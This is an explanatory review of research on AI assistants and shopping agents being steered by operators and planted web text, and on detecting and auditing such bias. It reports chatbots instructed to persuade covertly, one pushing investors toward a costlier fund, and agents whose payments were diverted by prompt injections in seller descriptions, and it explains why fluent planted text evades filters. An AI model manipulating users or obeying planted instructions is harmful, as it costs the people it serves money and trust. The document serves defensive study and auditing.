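| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference, but telling the chatbot to persuade more than doubled the share. The five models were about equally persuasive. Only 22.3% of readers noticed any bias in the openly persuasive chatbot, but those who did could usually name the right books.

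The labels and warning lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that readers saw the labels but didn't take them into account when they weighed the chatbot's arguments.

The sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the rest, so the experiment measures influence rather than harm. When the researchers offered readers $1 in place of their book, 30 to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups.

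### Steering people to the worse of two funds

A study of investment advice provides a clearer measure of harm. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had people choose between two funds that tracked the same fictional index and differed only in their fees. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while the other took 6 units and 3%. The final value is therefore proportional to

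(payment − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee).

For someone paying in 100 units at a time, this is 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 with the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second, so the second is better however the index performs. For payments of 66 units or less, the first fund is better. Participants had already fixed their payments and earned real money based on the result.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
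|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's, with the bank's interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. A chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by about 29 points. The drop is larger when compared with an honest chatbot. GPT-5 mini, the model behind the chatbot, identified the better fund in 99% of trials when the researchers asked it neutrally, and 87.2% of investors chose that fund when the chatbot promoted it. Measured from 87.2%, the drop is about 53 points.

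The chatbot was more persuasive than the untrained human advisers, whether it promoted the better fund or the worse one. It also appeared more persuasive than the professionals, but this is less certain because only 200 investors took part in that comparison. Being able to find the right answer without help gave investors limited protection. Among those who paid in 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse fund.

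Disclosure made no measurable difference here either, though it was vague. Investors learned that a participant representing the bank would earn a bonus depending on what they chose, but not which choice would earn it. The labels in the book experiment were specific and still had little effect. Neither experiment rules out that a better disclosure would work, and *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test set for advertising in chatbots' answers, notes that the question has received comparatively little systematic research.

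An older experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), had a similar result. Chatbots with a hidden incentive moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions more often than a neutral chatbot did. Chatbots can also steer people without a hidden incentive. ProMarket reports an experiment by Amit Zac and Michal Gal in which chatbots directed shoppers to established, more expensive brands with no clear gain in quality.

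### How often people check

Most people rarely check an assistant's sources, though doing so could protect them. Pew Research Center analysed nearly 69,000 Google searches made by 900 US adults in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*, people followed a link inside an AI summary only about 1% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with a summary and 15% of those without one.

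Chatbot users check references somewhat more. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but they hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Participants' satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

People differ widely in how often they check a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources outside the chatbot for all six of their questions, while 63 never did. Some participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) said that clicking through to a source felt like too much effort. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) often checked the links when the task was consequential, but another felt that having to check "seems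 to defeat the purpose of AI". These studies mostly concern information rather than purchases, and people may be more careful before spending, say, $180.

Clicking a citation is also a weak check for poisoning, because the link may lead to the planted page. Someone who opens the Reddit thread cited for a purifier recommendation will find the same planted praise that led to it. An independent review is a better check, if one exists.

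### What sways an agent that shops

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that companies now sell consumer agents that browse and buy on a person's behalf. However, it also reports that the provider of one large assistant scaled back in-chat checkout in March 2026 and returned purchases to the merchant's own site.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop to find out what such agents respond to. The agent saw a page with eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart. Across 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, the researchers randomly changed the products' positions, badges, prices and ratings. They then estimated a weight *b* for each feature. If a product's share of choices is *s* without the feature, its share with the feature is

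s × e^b ÷ (1 − s + s × e^b).

The table applies this to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The position and price rows are calculated from the published weights.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
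| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

A product with the shop's own badge could cost 65 to 138% more, depending on the model, and still sell as often as it would without the badge. Sellers usually can't award themselves that badge, but they can buy reviews to raise their ratings. Agents were slightly less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored". After an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

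Sellers can gain from wording alone. A second model rewrote one product's description in each category, with instructions not to invent features. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points. These gains don't show what a seller willing to invent features could achieve.

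### Are agents easier to sway than people?

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models and 30 people the same 50 pairs of products. Some products carried an added line, such as a best-seller claim, an expert's endorsement or an offer of free shipping. On average, the line made people 9.9 points more likely to choose the product. The effect was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 31.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.0 for GPT-4.1, 13.4 for GPT-5 and 7.7 for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

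The added lines affected only eight of the 17 models more than they affected people on average, which doesn't support the paper's conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure. The agents differed from people more consistently in their response to ratings. A higher rating raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 61.8 points, compared with 5 points for people, so fake reviews might influence an agent more than a slogan would. The human figures are rough because the group was small.

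When the products had identical ratings and prices, the effect of the added lines on GPT-5 rose to 53.3 points. There is no human figure for that test.

A claim's value to a seller also depends on how sensitive the agent is to price. In the price tests by Buecheler and colleagues, an expert's recommendation offset a price increase of 19.8% with GPT-4o and 1.6% with Claude Sonnet, or about $36 and $3 on the $180 purifier. Claude also favoured the recommended product at equal prices, but stopped choosing it once it cost slightly more. At the other extreme, Amazon's small Nova Micro model kept choosing a product with a strong best-seller claim at more than double the price.

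### Markets where agents pay

The agent in the mock shop decided from a single page, but in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents completed whole transactions in a simulated market built at Microsoft. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid for one.

The researchers then had some businesses add manipulative text to their descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews, health scares about rivals and prompt injections. The results varied widely by model:

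- Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted practically all of it.
- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although a strongly worded injection had some effect on Gemini.
- GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable, and injections often diverted all of their payments to the manipulative business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

Every model also favored the first offer it received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases even when the competing businesses were identical. GPT-4.1, the least affected, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13.3%. Position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models' choices. This differs from the mock shop, perhaps because these agents could talk to businesses before choosing. A seller in such a market may gain more from answering quickly than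 from planting text.

When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its lowest reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of these agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. The buyers in the software-tool market described above were newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also failed when sellers' false descriptions made good and bad tools look alike.

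### From a bad suggestion to a bad purchase

A person can still reject bad advice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, about a third of investors chose the better one anyway. A shopper may notice that a purifier's box says "HEPA-like", or pick the second suggestion instead of the first. When an agent has permission to buy, no person reviews its choice before the purchase. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Gemma's first choice broke a firm requirement in about three quarters of attacked cases. An agent that ordered its first choice would buy an unsuitable product in each of those cases.

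Bansal and colleagues' scoring makes the cost explicit:

customer's benefit = value of a suitable order − price paid.

An order that lacks any required item or feature has no value. If a suitable order is worth $40 and costs $20, the customer gains $20 from it but loses $20 on an unsuitable order at the same price. Rejecting a bad suggestion wastes only some time. The simulation leaves out returns and refunds, which would reduce the loss. *Get In, Decide, Prove* notes that a dispute over an agent's purchase can depend on what the agent was shown and what it accepted.

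How much freedom the user gives the agent therefore matters. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), the test instructions tell the agent to complete the purchase if the product is suitable and not to contact the user unless truly necessary. Nobody then reads the recommendation before the agent spends the money. However, an agent can compare every specification on 20 pages without getting tired, and a model that resists manipulation as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did may protect a hurried shopper. For *Agentic Marketing* (2026), Bursztyn, Imas and Jabarian registered a trial to test whether common marketing techniques lead people to choose clearly worse options more often than they lead AI to do so.

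None of the studies reported here follows planted text through to a real purchase. The web experiments measure only the assistant's answer. The experiments with people use an operator's instruction to persuade instead of planted text, and the shopping agents spent no real money.

The effect of poisoned advice on people's choices may depend on whether it argues for the product. In the book experiment, listing sponsored books first with neutral descriptions hardly changed what people chose, but active persuasion changed it a great deal. Planted text that only adds a name to a list may therefore have little effect on sales. But an assistant misled by a slanted page can also give reasons for its choice, as Gemma did when it ranked the unsuitable purifier first. Nobody has measured how many buyers such an answer would convince.

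## Can planted text be recognised by screening what goes in and what comes out?

Few people check the sources behind a recommendation, so the company running an assistant may have to check them instead. It can screen the text the assistant retrieves, the answer it writes, or both. Developers similarly filter training data, and employers search their logs for suspicious links. But retrieved text must be screened within seconds, and most of it is harmless.

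### Why garbled text is easy to catch

Many filters rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text token by token and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−sum of the logarithms of these probabilities ÷ N).

If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low because most words are fairly predictable from the ones before them. A string of unrelated words and symbols, like the one that promoted the ColdBrew Master coffee machine, scores high.

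*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity filters on similar strings, which attackers add to prompts to make chatbots ignore their safety rules. When the search for strings also kept perplexity low, the strings usually passed a filter that scored the whole prompt, but they worked less often. Scoring the prompt in short chunks made evasion harder, because normal sentences elsewhere in the prompt could no longer offset a garbled string's high perplexity.

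### Why fluent promotion gets through

A seller who writes normal sentences avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested whether perplexity could identify the recommendations planted in their simulated attack on deep-research agents. They compared 300 snippets from user-generated pages with planted text added to 300 ordinary snippets of the same length. They reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

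Perplexity under GPT-2, a small older model, gave an AUROC of 0.675. A related measure, based on how high each token ranks among the model's predictions, gave 0.615, and Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two models, gave 0.650. The planted snippets were more fluent than the ordinary ones, so even these weak results apply only to a filter that flags the least surprising text. The usual filter, which discards surprising text, would have scored about 0.33 to 0.39 and would tend to remove Reddit users' text with typos and slang while keeping the promotion.

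Reversing the filter is not a general solution. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) ran a perplexity test on fluent documents from a different attack and found AUROCs of 0.548, 0.760 and 0.197 on three text collections. In the third, on finance, the planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for the clean ones. A reversed filter would catch many of those planted passages, but it would also penalise the most fluent legitimate ones.

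People also find planted text harder to spot when it is fluent. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), ten annotators with research experience in language processing judged 600 documents. They flagged 83.3% of the documents planted by one older method and 56.7% of those planted by PoisonedRAG, but only 14.7% of those planted by a newer method that keeps the text fluent. They rated the newer method's documents somewhat less fluent than harmless ones (4.03 against 4.52), so a larger study might find a detectable difference.

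Keyword lists have a different weakness, because they can flag ordinary product descriptions. Nimase and colleagues used a list of 24 promotional words and 54 phrases, such as "top choice", and it flagged 6% of unedited descriptions. They then set a language-model judge to flag the same share of unedited descriptions. On average, the judge scored every effective attack differently from unedited text. At that threshold, however, several of the strong rewrites and the attack that used repeated attempts kept most of their gain in rank. The two filters caught different methods, so using both would catch more attacks but also flag more honest sellers.

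### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can screen text by its meaning, but each check takes time and money. Zhang and colleagues calculated the cost of one extra model call per retrieved page.

| Agent | Extra calls per question, user-generated pages only | Extra calls per question, all pages |
|---|---|---|
| STORM | 5.3 | 28.4 |
| Co-STORM | 2.1 | 12.5 |
| OmniThink | 1.4 | 5.9 |

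Checking only user-generated pages would add 7 to 11% to the agents' usual number of calls, and checking everything would add 33 to 61%. The smaller increase seems manageable, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many planted texts such a check would catch. A small trained classifier would need less computation per page, but they point out that it needs labelled examples of planted and ordinary comments and would always lag behind new attacks.

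The instructions given to the judge also matter. *SCI-Defense* (2026) asks a language model to score text on five persuasion devices. Stacked endorsements, appeals to popularity and attacks on named rivals should score high, while a single safety certificate or a plain star rating should score low. By design, the judge does not assess whether a claim is true or relevant, so it could miss a page that merely leaves out the purifier's filter grade. Omission was the most effective single technique against Gemma in Wen and colleagues' tests.

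Honest pages can also look like planted ones. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, note that a rewritten page may contain no false statement, and that good pages also have statistics, citations and an authoritative tone. They therefore trained a program to rank a rewritten page below the original and another relevant page, instead of removing it. They also gave the assistant written guidance on using sources, drawn from earlier successes and failures. Across seven rewriting methods and five models, the attacks' average success rate fell from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the assistants kept 94.1% of their use of harmless evidence. But the program learns to recognise rewriting, so it may also demote a page that an honest manufacturer has rewritten for AI systems.

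In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 1,200 ordinary pages and 2,000 pages optimised with eight families of GEO methods. AI had written or polished two thirds of the ordinary pages without any GEO aim. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, classified 84% of the test pages correctly. Yet it wrongly flagged about 81% of the ordinary pages that AI had written from scratch, compared with about 4% of the other ordinary pages, so it seems to have recognised AI writing rather than optimisation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, given no examples, caught 99% of the pages from one conspicuous method but only 4% and 7%, respectively, of those that people had optimised by hand.

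Chu and colleagues improved a small model by training it on pairs of pages, so that its score would rise when a page was optimised but stay the same when AI only corrected the language. Accuracy rose from 84% to 93%. The model wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary pages written by AI and 1% of other ordinary pages. It is the most reliable of their detectors, but the optimised pages it detects may be truthful.

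### GuardAgent

Shops face a narrower task, because they only have to judge the titles and descriptions that sellers submit. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027), in *GuardAgent*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, built a detector for shops whose recommenders run on language models. It learns written rules from its mistakes:

1. A language model drafts the first rules from a description of what attackers want. They cover signs such as odd characters, exaggerated claims and false urgency.
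2. The detector sees an original title beside a manipulated one, picks the one it considers manipulated and explains its choice. It then receives the correct answer.
3. After three mistakes, GPT-5 compares the failed pairs. It looks for signs the detector missed and for ordinary marketing language that misled it. It then revises the rules, preferably by narrowing an existing one.
4. To judge a new title, GPT-5 receives the current rules and the three most similar titles from past cases, with their correct labels. It answers yes or no and explains which rules apply.

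GuardAgent has a short-term memory for recent cases and the latest rules, and a long-term memory for older cases. On Amazon products, the full system caught 88% of manipulated titles. It caught 79% without the learned rules, 81% without the past cases, and 67% when it did not learn from mistakes in batches.

Yang and colleagues tested six known attacks on listings for musical instruments on Amazon and businesses on Yelp. Two add typos or punctuation, two swap in similar words, one appends positive words, and one has ChatGPT rewrite the title. They kept only the edits that got an item recommended to more people. In the table, "caught" is the share of manipulated titles flagged, and "false alarms" is the share of original titles flagged.

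| Detector | Amazon, caught | Amazon, false alarms | Yelp, caught | Yelp, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Language model alone | 32% | 2% | 17% | 0% |
| Language model with fixed rules | 75% | 8% | 48% | 0% |
| Language model with similar past cases | 79% | 5% | 65% | 4% |
| Small model fine-tuned on examples | 60% | 8% | 64% | 4% |
| GuardAgent | 88% | 3% | 68% | 1% |

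GuardAgent's overall accuracy was 93% on Amazon and 84% on Yelp. The perplexity filter missed nearly all the planted text, including the typos, perhaps because genuine product titles are already strings of loosely connected words. GuardAgent did worst on the swapped words, especially on Yelp, where business names vary so much that an unusual word is not suspicious.

Yang and colleagues trained GuardAgent on the six attacks and tested it on a seventh, DrunkAgent, which edits descriptions instead of titles. GuardAgent caught every case with almost no false alarms. However, the published example of DrunkAgent contains a blunt command to the recommender among rows of exclamation marks, so the result shows that the rules carry over to a conspicuous new attack, but not that they would catch one written in fluent prose. GuardAgent also needs correct answers to learn from, and a real shop may have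 them only for manipulation it has already found.

### How often an alarm is right

About 97% of GuardAgent's alarms on Amazon were correct, but half of the titles in the test were manipulated. In practice the share is probably much smaller, and this changes what an alarm means. If *p* is the share of texts that are planted, *c* the share of planted texts the detector catches and *f* the share of ordinary texts it wrongly flags, then

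share of alarms that are right = (p × c) ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is planted, and a detector catches 90% of planted texts and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 texts, it catches 90 of the 100 planted ones but also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms, or about 4%, are for planted texts. At the same rate of planting, about 3% of GuardAgent's alarms would be correct based on its Amazon results, and 6% based on its Yelp results. Even if a detector caught 90% of planted texts and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of ordinary ones, about half of its alarms would be false.

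A detector is much more useful where planting is common. Tang and colleagues traced 4.5% of cited pages directly to a Chinese GEO vendor's accounts. If the same share of texts were planted, about 68% of the alarms in the example would be right.

How much false alarms matter also depends on what happens to the flagged text. An assistant that silently drops each flagged page would lose, on average, fewer than one in 20 of the ordinary pages it retrieves. A moderator reviewing every alarm would go through about 22 harmless texts for each planted one, and automatic bans at that rate would be indefensible. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that strict filters may penalise small publishers that describe their own products honestly, while lax ones favour whoever can produce the most text.

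The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common optimisation is. Chu and colleagues ran their improved detector on 10,095 pages from Google and Gemini search results and flagged 8.9%. The share rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Because the detector wrongly flags AI-written pages more often, the spread of AI writing could explain part of that rise. Chu and colleagues call the figures estimates because nobody knows which of these pages their owners had optimised.

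### Screening accounts instead of articles

Evidence from many articles can make screening more reliable. Each article in the network Tang and colleagues studied looks ordinary, but the accounts behind them behave unusually. The researchers flagged an account if it promoted several clients, shared titles with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts. An annotator then judged 72 accounts from their full lists of articles, without seeing these signals. The annotator agreed with 92.3% of the flags, and the rule had flagged 92.3% of the accounts that the annotator assigned to the network. The rule would probably do worse on accounts picked at random, because these accounts had already turned up in searches for clients' names and planting was common among them.

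Coordination is also harder to disguise than wording. After the Chinese television exposé in March 2026, the network moved away from the ranked lists it had shown. Rankings fell from 50% of the network's promotional titles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, so a filter trained to recognise them would have missed a growing share of those titles. But accounts still worked together. When a regular pair of accounts copied an article, it typically appeared on the second platform 32 minutes after the first.

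This method would miss a single Reddit comment from an established account, which leaves no such pattern. An assistant's operator also may not have access to account histories on other companies' platforms. Articles can also spread beyond the accounts that first post them. When Tang and colleagues included likely copies on other sites, the network's share of cited pages rose from 4.5% to 7.2%, so removing everything the known accounts had posted would have left more than a third of those pages in place.

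### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

An operator can exclude whole sites instead of judging individual texts. Zhang and colleagues made Co-STORM ignore eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. A language model trained for grading scored the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth.

| Average per report | Without the block | With the block |
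|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources (0 means identical) | 0.604 | 0.585 |

The block stops the simulated attack, which relied on these platforms, and barely lowers the reports' quality and diversity scores. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it makes reports worse. They argue that the quality score mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity score does not fully capture what is distinctive about informal, first-hand accounts. Co-STORM also did not search for pages to replace the blocked ones, so each report drew on fewer sources.

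The objection to the scores is sound, but it doesn't show that the loss is large. An owner's complaint that a purifier broke after a month is valuable because the manufacturer would not publish it, and a report could lose that complaint without scoring lower for coverage or depth. However, both measured losses are small (0.04 points of quality and 0.019 of diversity), and the case for a larger loss rests on argument rather than measurement. People who had recently bought a purifier or cancelled a subscription could settle this by judging which of the two sets of reports gives more useful and correct advice.

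For now, blocking user-generated pages makes the most sense for topics such as supplements, where bad advice is dangerous and better sources exist, and the least sense for questions such as how to cancel a contract, where the company has a reason to give unhelpful guidance. OpenAI Deep Research cites almost no user-generated pages, which suggests that a commercial product can work without relying on them heavily. Blocking may do more harm to OmniThink's answers, since it retrieves fewer pages, but Zhang and colleagues tested the block only on Co-STORM. Blocking also doesn't stop sellers from planting text on their own websites, and Germain needed only his own website to plant the hot-dog ranking.

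### Checking the finished answer

Screening the answer doesn't depend on how the planted text got in, but a poisoned report does not stand out from clean ones. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. On a measure of similarity in overall meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the agent, while pairs of clean reports on the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. A second measure, which compares the texts word by word, showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. The attack adds or changes only a small part of the report, and the agent writes that part in its usual style.

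The clean reports in each pair answered different questions on the topic. Two clean reports on the same question would probably resemble each other more closely, so the comparison may somewhat understate how much a poisoned report stands out. A more basic problem with this kind of check is that an operator who had a clean report could simply give it to the user.

Detectors that look for promotional passages do not need a clean copy. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained detectors on 44,727 answers from AI search engines, about 14,000 of which contained an advertisement that a language model had inserted. They then changed the style of the advertisements, the model that wrote them, or both. Detectors that mark the exact position of an advertisement remained very effective. Simpler detectors that can run on a user's device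 were much less reliable after these changes.

It is unclear how well such detectors would work on poisoned recommendations. The advertisements in this test were added to finished answers, whereas in a poisoned answer the promoted product is one of several that the assistant describes in the same voice. A shopping answer also has to recommend something, so a detector that reacts to praise could flag honest recommendations as well.

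## How can an outsider test whether an assistant's advice is biased?

An outsider, such as a consumer group, a journalist or a rival seller, usually sees only questions and answers, while the company running the assistant can also inspect the system prompt, the retrieved pages and the memories stored for the user. Outsiders can count how often the assistant names a product, but a high count doesn't prove poisoning, because language models favour some brands and sources even when no one has attacked them.

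### Favourites that nobody planted

In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) put 80 Italian shopping questions about sport, fashion and beauty, insurance, and travel to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They collected 19,200 answers and compared how often the models named a brand with how often people searched for it on Google. With web search on, brands in the most popular fifth appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand in their sector.

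Turning on web search did not reduce this preference. For every tenfold increase in a brand's Google searches, the share of answers naming it rose by 0.87 percentage points with web search off and 0.89 with it on.

Popular brands may be better, so the researchers also tested the effect of the name alone. They gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. That page ranked higher on average under its real brand (3.21) than under an invented one (3.65). A less popular real brand also ranked 0.19 places above the invented one, but a more popular brand did not rank significantly higher than a less popular one on the same page. In this test, recognition of a brand name seems to have mattered more than the brand's popularity.

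*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a test of ten products with identical descriptions, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. Three models recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. When nothing else separates the products, even a slight preference can decide every answer, so this result shows a consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one.

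Models also favour particular sources. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found a preference for or against the source in 110 of 144 model-source pairs. The median score was +15 percentage points for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The models largely agreed with each other. For 10 of the 12 sources, no model preferred the source while another avoided it. Two assistants that recommend the same purifier may therefore share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is sound.

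### The same question, different answers

Answers also vary when nothing has changed. Researchers often measure this by overlap:

overlap = products named in both answers ÷ different products named in either answer.

If two answers each name three purifiers and share two of them, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (*If I Had to Buy Just ONE*) asked consumer assistants 117 product questions written by real users, repeating each question three times. The average overlap between repeats was 0.178 for ChatGPT, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.421 for Google's AI Overviews. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Even so, ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from those of AI Overviews. So if a product appears in one user's answer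 but not in another's, that is not a sign of a planted memory.

Rewording the question changes the answer further. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), who work at a company called Unusual, measured how much the brands recommended by OpenAI and Anthropic models overlapped from one answer to the next. The overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 for identical questions, 0.288 after a cosmetic change such as "top" for "best", and 0.135 when the rewording added a constraint. Their overlap for identical questions is higher than ChatGPT's 0.178 partly because they counted brands instead of individual products. More reasoning did not make the answers more consistent.

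The type of question also affects whether an answer names a given brand. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), the odds were 1.70 times as high for exploratory questions as for direct ones, and 0.73 times as high for comparison questions. An auditor who asks different types of question from two accounts could mistake this effect for bias.

### An audit, step by step

Suppose a buyer suspects that an assistant favours the $180 purifier. An auditor could test this as follows:

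1. Before collecting answers, the auditor decides what to count, such as answers that place the purifier in the top three. Choosing the measure afterwards makes it easy to find a pattern in noise.
2. The auditor writes many wordings of the question and uses the same ones in every condition. Some should include details that might act as a trigger, such as asthma.
3. The auditor asks each wording in several new conversations, alternating between conditions over the same days. Companies can change a system without announcing a new version, so Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends testing for drift over time.
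4. The auditor repeats the questions in a fresh account without memories or past conversations. Its location, language and model should match the buyer's, or the comparison will pick up those differences as well.
5. With web search off, the auditor pastes in descriptions of several purifiers and swaps the brand names between them. If one name does better whichever description it has, the model favours the name.
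6. If a bias appears, the auditor switches off one input at a time to find where it comes from.

A fair name swap uses other little-known real brands, because models tend to rank invented names lower. The auditor also has to remove model numbers and other clues to the brand. When Monaco and colleagues replaced all the names on a page, the models still guessed the original brand in 38% of cases.

The test should also use the product that consumers use. Many researchers use an API, a connection for programmers, because it is easier to automate. But when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to each assistant's website and API moments apart, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12.0% of the sites they displayed, and the two versions of Gemini shared 14.8%. The website and API may have run different models, so the API itself may not have caused the gap, but an audit of one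 still can't replace an audit of the other.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the purifier appears in 15% of answers in the buyer's account and 5% in the fresh one. With 10 runs in each, the auditor would expect 1.5 mentions against 0.5, which is no evidence of anything. The number needed depends on two choices. A significance level of 5% means a 5% chance of a false alarm when the true rates are equal, and a power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If the rates are *p* and *q*, and *m* is their average, then approximately

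runs in each condition = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)².

For 15% and 5%, this gives (0.832 + 0.352)² ÷ 0.01, or about 140 independent runs per condition. Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect, with a rise from 5% to 50% needing only about 15 per condition.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular brand might test 50 at once. At the 5% level, that would produce 2.5 false alarms on average even if the assistant favoured none of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.1% here. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.29, and the number of runs rises to about 305 in each condition. The same set of answers can be used to test all 50 brands.

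These numbers assume independent runs, but answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other. If *k* is the number of runs per wording and *r* is the correlation between them,

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r).

If an auditor runs 14 wordings 10 times each, and runs of the same wording have a correlation of 0.2, the 140 runs give only as much information as 50 independent ones. Asking 140 different wordings once each would be better. Using the same wordings in both accounts also helps, because the auditor can compare the rates wording by wording.

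Even 140 wordings of the same request are not fully independent, because they can lead the assistant to the same pages. A single planted comment on one of those pages, like those in the Cornell Tech experiments, could affect many of the runs. The auditor would then have good evidence about that request but little about other questions on air purifiers. Jack and colleagues account for this by treating each family of related questions as one unit when they calculate the uncertainty.

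A small pilot can show how to divide the runs. Żatuchin uses a measure of reliability, which is high when differences between questions are large compared with the variation between repeats. To reach a reliability of 0.8,

runs per question = 4 × variance between repeats ÷ variance between questions.

One or two runs were enough to distinguish 250 different questions. But for five versions of one question about gifts, the reliability was only 0.27 after five runs, and the margin of error was too wide to say how many runs would be enough. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew those numbers because they came from synthetic data. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on the method.

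### Switching off one input at a time

Once the auditor has found a bias, the next step is to see which input it depends on.

| Result | Most likely source | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The bias vanishes with web search off | Retrieved pages | The model doesn't know the brand without searching, or a memory or trained preference steers the search |
| The bias vanishes with memory off | A stored instruction | A genuine memory made the product a better match, or the fresh account differs in some other way |
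| The bias survives both | The system prompt or training | Product data or pasted text is still in the input, or the pages and a memory each produce the bias alone |

When two inputs cause a bias together, an auditor who turns off only one of them can miss the other. Suppose a planted memory names the seller's website as a trusted source. The memory can affect the answer only if the assistant searches the web and finds that site, so turning off either search or memory removes the bias. An auditor who turned off only search would blame the web page and miss the memory. Testing all four combinations of search and memory, each on or off, avoids this mistake and takes about 560 independent runs in the earlier example.

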